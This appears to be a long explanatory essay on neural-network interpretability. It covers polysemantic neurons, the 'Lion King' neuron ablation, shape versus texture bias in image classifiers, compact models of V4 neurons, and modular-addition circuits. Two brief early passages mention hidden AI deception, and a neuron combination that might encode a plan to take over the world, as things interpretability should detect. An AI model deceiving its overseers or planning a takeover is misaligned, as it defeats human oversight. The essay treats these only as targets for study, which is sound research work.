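The essay has a partial answer. Cammarata says that we should treat a neuron's two or three meanings as a group, because the network presumably puts them together for being similar in some way that matters to the network. This may well be right, but it is hard to test, since the only evidence of the similarity may be that the meanings share a neuron. People are also good at finding connections after the fact. Hyperdimensional illustrates Cammarata's view with an invented neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, all of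 which Italy produces. The example shows that things that seem unrelated can have a single explanation, but also how easily one could invent an explanation for things that really are unrelated. The remedy is to choose the description first and then test it on new inputs, as the team did with drawn curves.

According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also thinks it may be possible to understand some of what a neuron does but hard to guarantee that nothing is missing. A neuron for pointed objects could have a quite different role when it fires together with, say, a neuron for socks. Nanda's example of such a role is a plan to take over the world. According to HeadTopics, he also says that a full understanding has to explain how neurons connect into circuits.

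Cammarata argues that understanding accumulates as in a crossword, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours can mean. He also expects larger models to be easier to understand in one respect, because their neurons are more specialised. He therefore thinks it may be simpler to map a whole network and then look up something like deception than to search for deception directly. This strategy is reasonable but could fail. Crossing words can expose a wrong answer in a crossword, but a neuron with an overlooked second role might fit its neighbours on every input that anyone has tried.

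Mowshowitz calls the essay a solid contribution that is overstated in places. He warns against reading its numbers as a jump from 1.7% to 90%, because the two figures come from different models and use different measures.

### Removing the "Lion King" neurons

The essay also describes an edit to Qwen3-32B, which answers a riddle about the film *The Lion King* with "Scar". After Cammarata removed 18 neurons that he had identified as a "Lion King" group, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the probability of "Scar" at 0.91.

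Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how much such an experiment proves, using smaller models and groups of 12 neurons. In questions about capital cities, setting the 12 neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' outputs with their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because those outputs were nearly the same for every question. The model needed these outputs, but they contained no visible information about the particular city, so the zeroing result alone did not show that the neurons stored knowledge of capitals.

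Yavuz got a more encouraging result with riddles. He recorded the outputs of 12 neurons while a model processed a simpler question, such as who the main character of *The Lion King* is, and copied them into the model's run on the riddle. In 28 of 32 cases across three models, the model then preferred the simpler question's answer. Often only a few of the 12 neurons were needed, and in 17 of those 28 cases, either of two groups with no neuron in common was enough. Yavuz did not test Cammarata's 18 neurons and doesn't claim to refute Cammarata's result. His experiments suggest that neurons can carry specific content, but that a list of 18 may be one of several equally good lists.

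### Other evidence about neurons in language models

Some independent work supports the view that neurons are reasonable units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, found that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studied transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce what a layer computes, and found that many of their features were essentially single neurons.

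The same paper reports signs of superposition where the toy model predicts it. When a narrow "student" network learned to imitate a wider layer, it appeared to represent about as many of the original neurons in superposition as it copied outright. The evidence is only suggestive, because the measure was lenient and did not separate represented neurons from others very well.

In *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, Nordfors (2026) looked in Qwen3.8-27B for neurons that respond to a topic, such as ecology, or to an abstract pattern, such as a tipping point. Very few responded to only one, and he silenced 40,000 to 53,000 neurons to remove a single topic or pattern. This doesn't directly contradict a figure of 90%, because a neuron can have one main function and still contribute a little to many others. Nordfors doesn't describe how he made his maps of neurons, so it is hard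 to know how much weight to give them.

### A shared shape and superposition

If the V explains most of what 4e:55 does, the neuron is no longer a good example of arbitrary packing. It would still be a mistake to conclude that the layer has no superposition. Suppose that one neuron detects V shapes and another detects fur, and that the next layer computes

```
cat     = max(0, V + fur − 1)
car     = max(0, V − fur)
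cushion = max(0, fur − V)
```

where the cushion is round and furry.

| Present | V neuron | Fur neuron | Cat, car, cushion |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| car | 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| cushion | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| car and cushion | 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 |

Each neuron has one clear meaning, and the two properties fit into two neurons without overlap. But if we count objects as the features, two neurons hold three features, their directions overlap, and the last row has the sort of confusion that superposition produces. The numbers are the same either way, so whether this layer is in superposition depends on which list of features we choose. We can't tell which list is right for InceptionV1 just from finding that cats and cars share a shape. The example also supports Nanda's point about combinations, since "cat" appears in neither neuron's description.

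So the V shape removes a famous piece of evidence for superposition but provides little evidence against it. Other evidence from InceptionV1 is also ambiguous. Gorton used sparse autoencoders to split some of the model's mixed neurons into simpler features, but as *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes, such methods can find interpretable features even without superposition.

The claim about 4e:55 is easier to check. Someone could show the neuron plain Vs of various widths and angles, without fur or shiny metal, and measure its response. Its incoming weights would also provide evidence. *DUNE* (2026) describes a method that groups the examples that excite a neuron by which of its incoming weights they use, then splits the neuron into parts that add up to the original. If cats and cars excite 4e:55 through the same inputs from edges and contours, the V is a real part of the computation.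 If cats excite it mostly through inputs for fur and eyes, and cars through inputs for metal and windscreens, the neuron is closer to two detectors with a common output, and the V might be a coincidence.

The most direct test of whether InceptionV1 packed cats and cars together arbitrarily would be to retrain it from different random starting weights. In the toy model, the starting weights determine which features share a neuron, so if the packing is arbitrary, the retrained copies should usually pair cats with something else. If the shared shape is the reason, many of the copies should again have a neuron for cats, cars and the corners of pool tables.

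## Whether image classifiers rely on shape or texture

InceptionV1 has curve detectors and fur detectors in the same layer, so its parts alone don't tell us whether it recognises a cat by its outline or by its fur. The edge filters can't settle this either, because later layers can use their outputs in both ways. Suppose a vertical edge filter, followed by a threshold, gives these outputs for two patches:

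```
two sides      scattered
1  0  0  1     1  0  1  0
1  0  0  1     0  1  0  1
1  0  0  1     1  0  0  1
```

A later neuron that adds up all the filter's outputs gives 6 for both patches. It measures the amount of vertical edge, which is a simple kind of texture information. Another neuron that uses the same filter, with weights of 1 in the outer columns and −1 in the inner ones, gives 6 for the first patch and 4 − 2 = 2 for the second, so it responds more strongly to an object with two straight sides.

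Researchers have therefore tried to infer the strategy from behaviour, by changing photographs and recording the answers. They still disagree about the result.

### The cue-conflict test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made images whose shape and texture belong to different categories. They started with pictures from 16 everyday categories, including 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 textures, such as elephant skin or a crowd of bottles. They kept only the pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. A style transfer program then combined pairs of these into 1,280 new images. One was a cat with elephant skin, which ResNet-50 classified as an Indian elephant with a probability of 64%.

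Ten people saw the same images for a fraction of a second each and clicked one of the 16 categories. The score is the share of shape choices among answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

InceptionV1 chose the texture more than twice as often as the shape, even though it has curve detectors. People mostly chose the shape, even when the experimenters told them to ignore it.

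Geirhos and colleagues had first tested networks on images with no texture, including black silhouettes and line drawings made with Canny's detector. The networks did much worse than people, but possibly only because such images look very unlike the training photographs. The conflict images partly avoid this problem. The networks' preference for texture was weaker in another control, which used pictures of textures cut into the shapes of objects, so the strength of the preference depends on how the images are made.

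### Training on stylised images

To find out where the preference comes from, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This mostly preserved the shapes of objects but left their textures of little use for identifying them. ResNet-50 chose the shape in 81% of cases after training on these images, compared with 22% after training on the original photographs.

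The new network had the same architecture, so convolution does not force a network to prefer texture, and the preference depends at least partly on the training images. The new network also reached a top-5 accuracy of 82.6% on ordinary photographs, while an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 16.4% on stylised ones. However, the new network had an advantage in this comparison because it started from weights already trained on ordinary photographs.

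### Classifying from small patches

A network might prefer texture simply because it is enough for the task. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how far a network can get without knowing how the parts of an image are arranged. They replaced most of the 3×3 filters in ResNet-50 with 1×1 filters, so that even the last convolutional layer sees only a small patch at each position. The resulting "BagNet" calculates the evidence for each category c from each patch separately and takes the average over all P patches:

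```
evidence(c) = (1/P) · Σ(p)  w_c · h(p)
```

Here h(p) is a list of 2,048 features of patch p, and w_c is the list of weights for category c. Rearranging the patches does not change the average. Five wheels scattered over an image would therefore give a BagNet more evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle would.

Geirhos and colleagues compared BagNets with an unrestricted ResNet-50. The table gives top-5 accuracy for networks trained and tested on the same kind of image.

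| Network | Patch size in pixels | Ordinary ImageNet | Stylised ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9×9 | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 17×17 | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 33×33 | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| ResNet-50 | unrestricted | 92.9% | 79.0% |

A BagNet with 17×17 patches is about as accurate as AlexNet. Small patches are evidently enough to classify most ordinary photographs, but they are much less useful once the textures have been replaced.

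We can also see which patches a BagNet uses. It recognised the tench, a large fish, partly by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers often hold up their catch in photos. It recognised flamingos by their beaks, which are small shapes, so local evidence includes more than texture.

BagNets show that this strategy can work, but an ordinary network may work differently. Brendel and Bethge tested this by hiding parts of a photograph separately and then together. Suppose a wheel contributes 3 to the evidence for a bicycle and a frame contributes 2. In a BagNet, hiding both removes 3 + 2 = 5. Suppose another network adds 4 more when the wheel and frame are in the right arrangement. Hiding the wheel then removes 7 and hiding the frame removes 6, but hiding both removes 9, which is less than the sum of the separate effects, 7 + 6 = 13.

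By this measure, VGG-16 behaved much like a BagNet, with little interaction between parts of the image more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper networks showed more interaction, so the bag-of-patches description fits ResNet-50 less well than VGG-16.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) criticises the conflict images. Their supposed textures also contain colours and pieces of contour, and they cover the background as well as the object, which gives the texture category more area. People answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

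Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting photographs into a 3×3 or 6×6 grid and shuffling the pieces. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but mostly preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. They tested twenty people and twelve networks on photographs from 16 categories. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

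| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The 6×6 shuffle hurt performance by far the most. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape, or the shapes of an object's parts. Modern training made ResNet-50 much less dependent on local shape. CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, was the network closest to people.

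The preference for local shape isn't universal. In 12% of ImageNet's categories, smoothing the texture did at least as much damage as the 6×6 shuffle. The categories least dependent on local shape included corn, zebras, guacamole and stone walls. Networks trained on aerial photographs depended more on texture.

Shuffling also creates artificial edges where the pieces meet. As a control, Burgert and colleagues drew the edges from an 8×8 shuffle onto unshuffled photographs. The basic ResNet-50 scored 54% on these and 7% on the shuffled photographs, while ConvNeXt V2 scored 91% and 35%. The artificial edges can't explain the whole effect, but they probably account for a good part of it in the basic ResNet-50.

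### Why the two designs can disagree

The conflict test measures preference, or which cue determines the classification when shape and texture conflict. The suppression test measures reliance, or how much accuracy on ordinary photographs depends on a cue. The same network can therefore show a preference for texture in the first test and appear to rely on shape in the second.

Imagine a network that gets 2 units of evidence for a cat from its shape and 3 from its fur. In the conflict test, the category with more evidence wins. In the suppression test, an answer counts only if its evidence is above 3.5. (Burgert and colleagues similarly required a probability above 0.5.)

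| Image | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary cat | cat 2 + 3 = 5 | correct |
| cat shape with elephant skin | cat 2, elephant 3 | texture wins |
| shape removed | cat 0 + 3 = 3 | wrong |
| a third of the texture removed | cat 2 + 2 = 4 | correct |
| all the texture removed | cat 2 + 0 = 2 | wrong |

If an experimenter removes all the shape but only a third of the texture, the network will seem to depend on shape and not texture. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. These percentages are on different scales, so we can't compare them directly, but the two treatments may not have been equally severe.

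Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put them on one scale. They describe each image with hand-designed measurements and calculate how well these separate the categories:

```
J = (spread between categories) / (spread within categories)

damage = 1 − J(changed images) / J(original images)
```

If J falls from 2 to 1.2, for example, the damage is 0.4. Jiang and colleagues then compared blurring an image, which weakens texture, with bending it, which distorts shape, at equal levels of damage. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from bending, which suggests that they rely more on texture.

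This seriously challenges Burgert and colleagues' conclusion, but it doesn't isolate the effect of matching the damage, because Jiang and colleagues also replaced the bilateral filter with a Gaussian blur and the shuffle with bending. At one pair of settings that they had not matched, four of the five networks already lost more from blurring than from bending. A Gaussian blur also weakens fine contours, so some of the loss may reflect reliance on shape. The answer seems to depend on the choice of treatments as well as on their strength.

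### Separate scores for shape and texture

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found further problems with the conflict test. People asked to name both cues in its images identified 78% of the shapes but only 42% of the textures. Humans may therefore seem to prefer shape partly because the textures are hard to recognise.

The score is also a ratio, so a network that identifies 80% of the shapes and 20% of the textures gets the same score as one that identifies 8% and 2%. This matters for networks trained to resist small malicious changes to an image, which look much more shape-based than ordinary networks on the conflict test. In Kim and colleagues' test, the most strongly trained of these networks recognised both shapes and textures less well than an ordinary ResNet-50.

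That test shows the cues separately, with shape as white contours on black and texture as rearranged patches from inside an object. It uses ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape and ten that they recognise mainly by texture. The score is the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position of the correct category in the network's list of answers. Second place therefore scores 0.5 and hundredth place 0.01.

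| Network | Shape score | Texture score |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| AlexNet | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| VGG-16 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Swin-B (a vision transformer) | 0.80 | 0.75 |

BagNet-9 performs as expected from its design, and ResNet-50 is about balanced. The two columns use different categories and may not be equally difficult, so comparing networks is safer than comparing columns. Kim and colleagues judged their test partly by whether it gave the results they expected for various training methods, which is weaker than checking it against a known strategy.

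The tests agree more about training with language. Several versions of CLIP relied more on shape than texture in Kim and colleagues' test, as did several versions of DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard networks still mostly follow texture on its conflict images, but that language guidance during training shifts them towards shape. CLIP was also the network closest to people in the suppression test. Whichever test one prefers, these results are fairly good evidence that the training signal affects whether a network relies on shape or texture.

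### Similar filters with different preferences

In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained a ResNet-34 on ordinary photographs and also trained it to imitate a second network, which had learned from a camera that records only changes in brightness. The ResNet-34's share of shape choices in the conflict test rose from 21% to 38%. Across all its first-layer filters, the average similarity between colour channels and between neighbouring weights stayed close to that of an ordinary ResNet-34. These averages barely reflect the shift towards shape, but they are coarse measures, and some individual filters may have changed.

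Kihara and colleagues also trained a network to imitate one that had seen only Canny edge maps. It improved at recognising sketches by 4.2 percentage points, almost as much as the first network (4.4 points), but it chose the shape in only 27% of conflict images, far less often than the first network.

### Strategies that still fit the evidence

ResNet-50 can recognise objects drawn as white contours on a black background, which is hard to explain if it uses only texture. But it also calls a cat with elephant skin an elephant, so it can't be relying only on whole outlines. At least two other strategies fit much of the evidence. The network might collect small pieces of contour and texture while ignoring their arrangement, or it might also combine those pieces into larger shapes.

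The 6×6 shuffle is not well suited to distinguishing between these two strategies. It cuts a 224-pixel image into pieces about 37 pixels wide. A 33×33 patch fits inside one piece at only 5 of every 37 positions in each direction, so the shuffle leaves about (5/37)² ≈ 2% of such patches intact. Even a BagNet with 33×33 patches, which ignores how the patches are arranged, could therefore lose a lot of accuracy, so the large drop for ResNet-50 is compatible with both strategies.

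Brendel and Bethge's hiding test is more informative and suggests that deeper networks do combine distant parts of an image to some extent. The test measures how much the parts interact, but researchers have to look at the weights to find out what the network computes from them. A neuron that uses curve detectors to find an outline should have its positive weights in particular places, while one that treats curves as a texture should weight all positions about equally.

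## Small networks whose whole computation has been worked out

Experiments on ResNet-50's behaviour are consistent with several strategies the network could be using, and it has too many weights for anyone to trace them all. Researchers have worked out much more of the computation in two kinds of smaller network. One predicts how a single neuron in a monkey's brain responds to images, and the other adds numbers.

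### Compressing a model of V4 neurons

Neurons in the macaque's visual area V4 respond to edges, curves, textures and colours, and a single filter can't predict their responses. In *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2023) looked for models that predict these responses well and are small enough to interpret.

They first trained a large model on recordings from three monkeys. The recordings came from 44 sessions, each with about 50 neurons and 2,000 images. The model passes an image through the early and middle layers of ResNet-50, feeds the result to 25 small networks and averages their predictions. It has 60 million parameters. For the typical neuron in sessions kept out of training, it predicted 60% of the variation in responses, after a correction for noise. A linear model on ResNet-50's features predicted 45%.

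The first of the two compression steps was distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one. The large model predicted each neuron's responses to 12 million photographs, and a network with five layers of 100 filters learned to reproduce those predictions. Training the small network directly on the recordings gave only 11%, because a few thousand images were not enough.

The second step, pruning, removes filters that contribute little. Cowley and colleagues removed the filters whose output varied least, as long as the remaining ones still accounted for 90% of the variation in their layer's output, and then retrained the network. This produced a separate compact model for each of 219 neurons, typically with 164 filters. These models have roughly 12,000 parameters, about 5,000 times fewer than the large model, and they predicted 55% of the variation in the neurons' responses.

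The ImageNet classifiers that Lillicrap and Kording discussed did not readily compress below about 100,000 parameters, but predicting one neuron's responses is a much narrower task than recognizing a thousand kinds of object. Compressing models to make them readable is an older idea. Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2020), in *Interpretable modeling of neurons in cortical area V4*, used compressed networks because the usual models of V4 had hundreds of filters. *Compression-enabled interpretability of voxelwise encoding models* applies the idea to models of human brain scans.

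### Shared filters and a narrow later stage

The compact models have about 50 filters in each of the first three layers but only five to ten in each of the last two. Cowley and colleagues call this drop the consolidation step. They pruned the last layers first, but pruning in the opposite order left more filters overall and the same drop, so the pruning order doesn't explain it.

The early layers of different compact models had similar filters and similar activity, while the later layers differed much more. To test whether V4 neurons could share their early processing, Cowley and colleagues trained one model in which all 219 neurons shared the filters in the first three layers. Ten filters per layer were enough to beat the linear model that used ResNet-50's features, and the gains levelled off at around 50 filters.

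Freezing these shared filters at random values made the predictions worse, but by less as the number of filters grew. This fits the earlier guess about why Chowers and Weiss's frozen random filters did little harm.

### How one compact model detects dots

Cowley and colleagues then studied a compact model that responds most strongly to a few small dots. None of its filters looks like a dot. They removed filters one at a time and found that the model's preference for small dots over large ones depended on one filter in the fourth layer, but not on any single filter in the third. Removing 40 of the 54 third-layer filters at once had little effect on this preference.

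Among the 12 filters that mattered most, six carried out a simple computation. Four respond to the curved corners of a dot, one for each corner. The other two lower the output when there are large edges. On a small dot, the four corners are close together, so the four responses overlap and add up. On a large dot, they are too far apart to overlap. Here is the computation at one position, with made-up numbers and a bias of −6:

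| Dot | Corner filters | Large-edge filters | Sum with bias | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 4 × 1 = 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| small | 4 × 3 = 12 | −1 | 5 | 5 |
| large | 1 × 3 = 3 | −4 | −7 | 0 |

The real model still responds weakly to a large dot. The remaining six filters seemed to be redundant or to have weaker effects. The model responds more strongly to several dots than to one, mostly because of the fourth-layer filter, which has its largest weights around its rim.

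### What the researchers tested in the monkeys

Cowley and colleagues used the compact models to choose or create images, then showed them to two monkeys in later sessions and recorded 78 neurons.

| Images | Change in the neurons' average response |
|---|---|
| the model's favourites among 500,000 photographs | +137% |
| synthetic images that maximise the model's output | +153% |
| photographs slightly altered to raise the output | +84% |
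| photographs slightly altered to lower the output | −33% |

The first two rows use randomly chosen photographs as the baseline, and the last two use the unaltered versions. The alterations are the most demanding test. They changed pixels by about 4% of the brightness range on average, and out of countless possible changes that small, the ones selected using the models shifted real neurons' responses in the predicted direction.

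The models made one wrong prediction, that synthetic images would excite the neurons more than the best photographs did. The two worked about equally well, so the models evidently overestimate responses to images that look unlike photographs. The experimenters also couldn't be sure they were recording the same neurons on different days, so they paired each neuron with the compact model that best predicted its responses to other images.

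They confirmed that some real V4 neurons behave like dot detectors, but did not test whether this preference comes from combining four corner signals and subtracting large edges. Tracing or disrupting the connections in the brain could test that. *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex* (Cowley, Stan and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the work, still describes the mechanism as a hypothesis. It also reports strong compression of models for two other visual areas, V1 and IT.

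The dot circuit describes the compact model well, but it is only a candidate account of the neuron, because the typical compact model misses 45% of the variation. It isn't an account of the 60-million-parameter model either, because distillation copies a network's outputs, and a small copy could produce them in a different way.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, that is, to add them and keep only the remainder after dividing by 113. A 12-hour clock adds modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The network has one attention layer, which combines information from the two numbers, followed by 512 ReLU neurons. Its training data contained 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

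Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns each number into an angle. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The number a corresponds to the angle wa, which the network represents by its cosine and sine. Adding 113 to a turns the angle through k full circles, which changes nothing, so the remainder takes care of itself. The rest is school trigonometry:

```
cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)
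sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

score(c) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)
         = cos(w(a+b−c))
```

The score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer. The network calculates a score for every c from 0 to 112 and outputs the c with the highest score. For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the output layer can store them as weights. The first two lines are harder for a network because they multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b.

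Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, with k = 1, so that each step is 51.4°. The number 5 has cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and 4 has cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The formulas give

```
cos = (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22
sin = (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) =  0.97
```

This is the angle 102.9°, which belongs to the number 2, and 5 + 4 = 9 leaves a remainder of 2. The table gives the scores for k = 1 and two other values of k.

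| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

One value of k would be enough in exact arithmetic, but the right answer may lead by only a tiny margin. Modulo 113 with k = 1, it scores 1 and the numbers next to it score 0.998. The network adds the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With equal weights, the right answer then scores 5 and the numbers next to it score −1.97.

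### Evidence from weights and ablations

These five frequencies are visible in the weights. In the table of numbers that represents the inputs, only six of the 56 possible frequencies have any real strength, and later parts of the network use five of them. The weights from the neurons to the scores should consist of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. These patterns account for all of the weights except a remainder of less than 0.55% of their size. Nanda and colleagues then measured the neurons' output along each pattern, and the cosine or sine of w(a + b) explained between 93% and 98% of its variation.

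The network produces about 1.4 million scores, one for each combination of a, b and c. The formula explains 95% of their variation with five adjustable numbers, the weights of the five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the loss on unseen sums fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the formula evidently leaves out mostly noise.

Ablations support this explanation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' output raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 expected from random guessing.

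The explanation is weaker for the middle of the network. Nanda and colleagues could approximate 433 of the 512 neurons with products of cosines and sines at a single frequency, and substituting these approximations for the neurons raised the loss by only 3%. But the approximations describe the neurons' outputs without fully explaining how the network computes the products.

The account also explains why the network got the training examples right early on but failed on unseen sums until around the 10,000th pass through the data, when its performance jumped. This pattern is called grokking. Nanda and colleagues tested earlier versions of the network using only the five frequencies and found that these had begun to improve the answers long before the jump. The jump came while weight decay was shrinking the weights and removing the memorised answers.

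According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers have demonstrated such progress measures most completely in grokking. The measures are retrospective, though, because someone has to understand the finished circuit to know which frequencies to track. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come.

### Clock and pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found that some used a different algorithm. They call Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the "clock" and the new one the "pizza". The pizza network had no real attention, because its attention layer gave both numbers equal weight.

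Both algorithms start by placing the numbers on circles. The pizza algorithm then takes the midpoint between the two numbers:

```
midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) · ( cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2) )
```

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, like the cut across a pizza. For example, 1 + 1 and 5 + 4 are both 2 modulo 7. With k = 1, their midpoints are (0.62, 0.78) and (−0.56, −0.70), on opposite sides of the centre. To get the same answer from both, the network needs absolute values, which two ReLU neurons can compute, as in InceptionV1's second layer. Zhong and colleagues use the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, which removes the sign and doubles the angle. If the midpoint is (x, y), then

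```
cos-like part = |x| − |y|
sin-like part = ( |x+y| − |x−y| ) / √2
```

For 5 + 4 these are −0.14 and 0.79, an angle of 100°, close to the 102.9° that belongs to 2. The scores for 1, 2 and 3 are 0.53, 0.81 and 0.47, so the answer is right. Trained networks use a more complicated combination of absolute values than this one. In general, the scores are approximately

```
score(c) = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))
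```

The first factor, which is missing from the clock algorithm, causes a weakness in the pizza algorithm. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. A pizza network therefore needs several circles, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another.

To tell the two algorithms apart, Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in each network. The pizza network's accuracy then dropped to zero at particular differences between a and b, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the pizza network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

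Among networks trained with intermediate amounts of attention, those with less mostly learned the pizza algorithm and those with more learned the clock algorithm, with a fairly sharp transition between them. In wider networks, the transition came at a higher level of attention. Reordering and rescaling the neurons is not enough to turn one algorithm into the other.

Many networks learned neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of the networks with two to four layers, placed the numbers on circles. Zhong and colleagues left the others for future study.

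### One algorithm or two

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that clock and pizza networks follow one template, which it calls the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, though each remainder alone fits several numbers in that range.

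The scores for 5 + 4 work similarly. With k = 1, the candidates with positive scores are 1, 2 and 3. With k = 2 they are 2, 5 and 6, and with k = 3 they are 0, 2 and 4. Only 2 is in all three sets. The sets aren't true remainder classes, because 7 is prime, which is why the theorem is only "approximate". The paper proves that the number of frequencies needed for a good margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the number in trained networks grew the same way.

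The paper's first hypothesis was that networks learn the exact theorem when the modulus has factors. Networks did favour frequencies that divide the modulus, but they also used others. The looser template was based on that finding, so it was less likely to fail than one fixed in advance.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. They downloaded trained clock and pizza networks from Zhong and colleagues' collection and examined together the inputs to all the neurons of one frequency. In both networks, these inputs formed the same flat disc of midpoints, and the neurons were most active when a and b were close. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two kinds were almost indistinguishable by this measure.

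A little algebra shows how this could fit the earlier evidence for the clock. Suppose a neuron's input is

```
cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2·cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)
```

where φ is a constant. A ReLU adds a component at twice the frequency of a wave, because max(0, cos t) ≈ 0.32 + 0.50·cos t + 0.21·cos 2t. Here, the doubled component is cos(w(a+b) + 2φ), the kind of term that Nanda and colleagues found in the neurons' output. Its presence therefore doesn't prove that attention did the multiplying.

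The shared disc is good evidence that the neurons receive similar input in both kinds of network, but weaker evidence that the whole networks run the same algorithm, because the scores Zhong and colleagues measured differed between them. The template of overlapping candidate sets fits both networks, but it can't be used to predict that only one of them will fail at certain differences when it has a single circle. It is too coarse to replace the separate descriptions for predicting, editing and rebuilding the networks.

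### What made these accounts possible

Small size helped in both cases, but it wasn't enough by itself. The addition network has about 227,000 parameters, based on its layer sizes, which is nearly 20 times as many as a compact V4 model. People can understand it because five frequencies and a few trigonometric identities describe most of those parameters. A network without such regularity would have fewer weights after compression but would still be hard to explain.

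It also helped to know the task. Mathematicians already use waves to study addition modulo a number, so Nanda and colleagues recognized the five frequencies as meaningful as soon as they saw them, but nobody knows in advance what a V4 neuron is for. Cowley and colleagues picked the dot detector because its preferred images were easy to name, and they placed some of the other neurons under "miscellaneous", so the dot detector may be easier to explain than most of the 219 neurons.

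The third advantage was that people could check the networks' answers. Nanda and colleagues could run all 12,769 sums and compare every score with a formula. For V4, the right answers are the responses of the monkey's neurons, which are known only for the images the monkey has been shown. A photograph classifier has no formula for the right answer and too many possible inputs to check them all.

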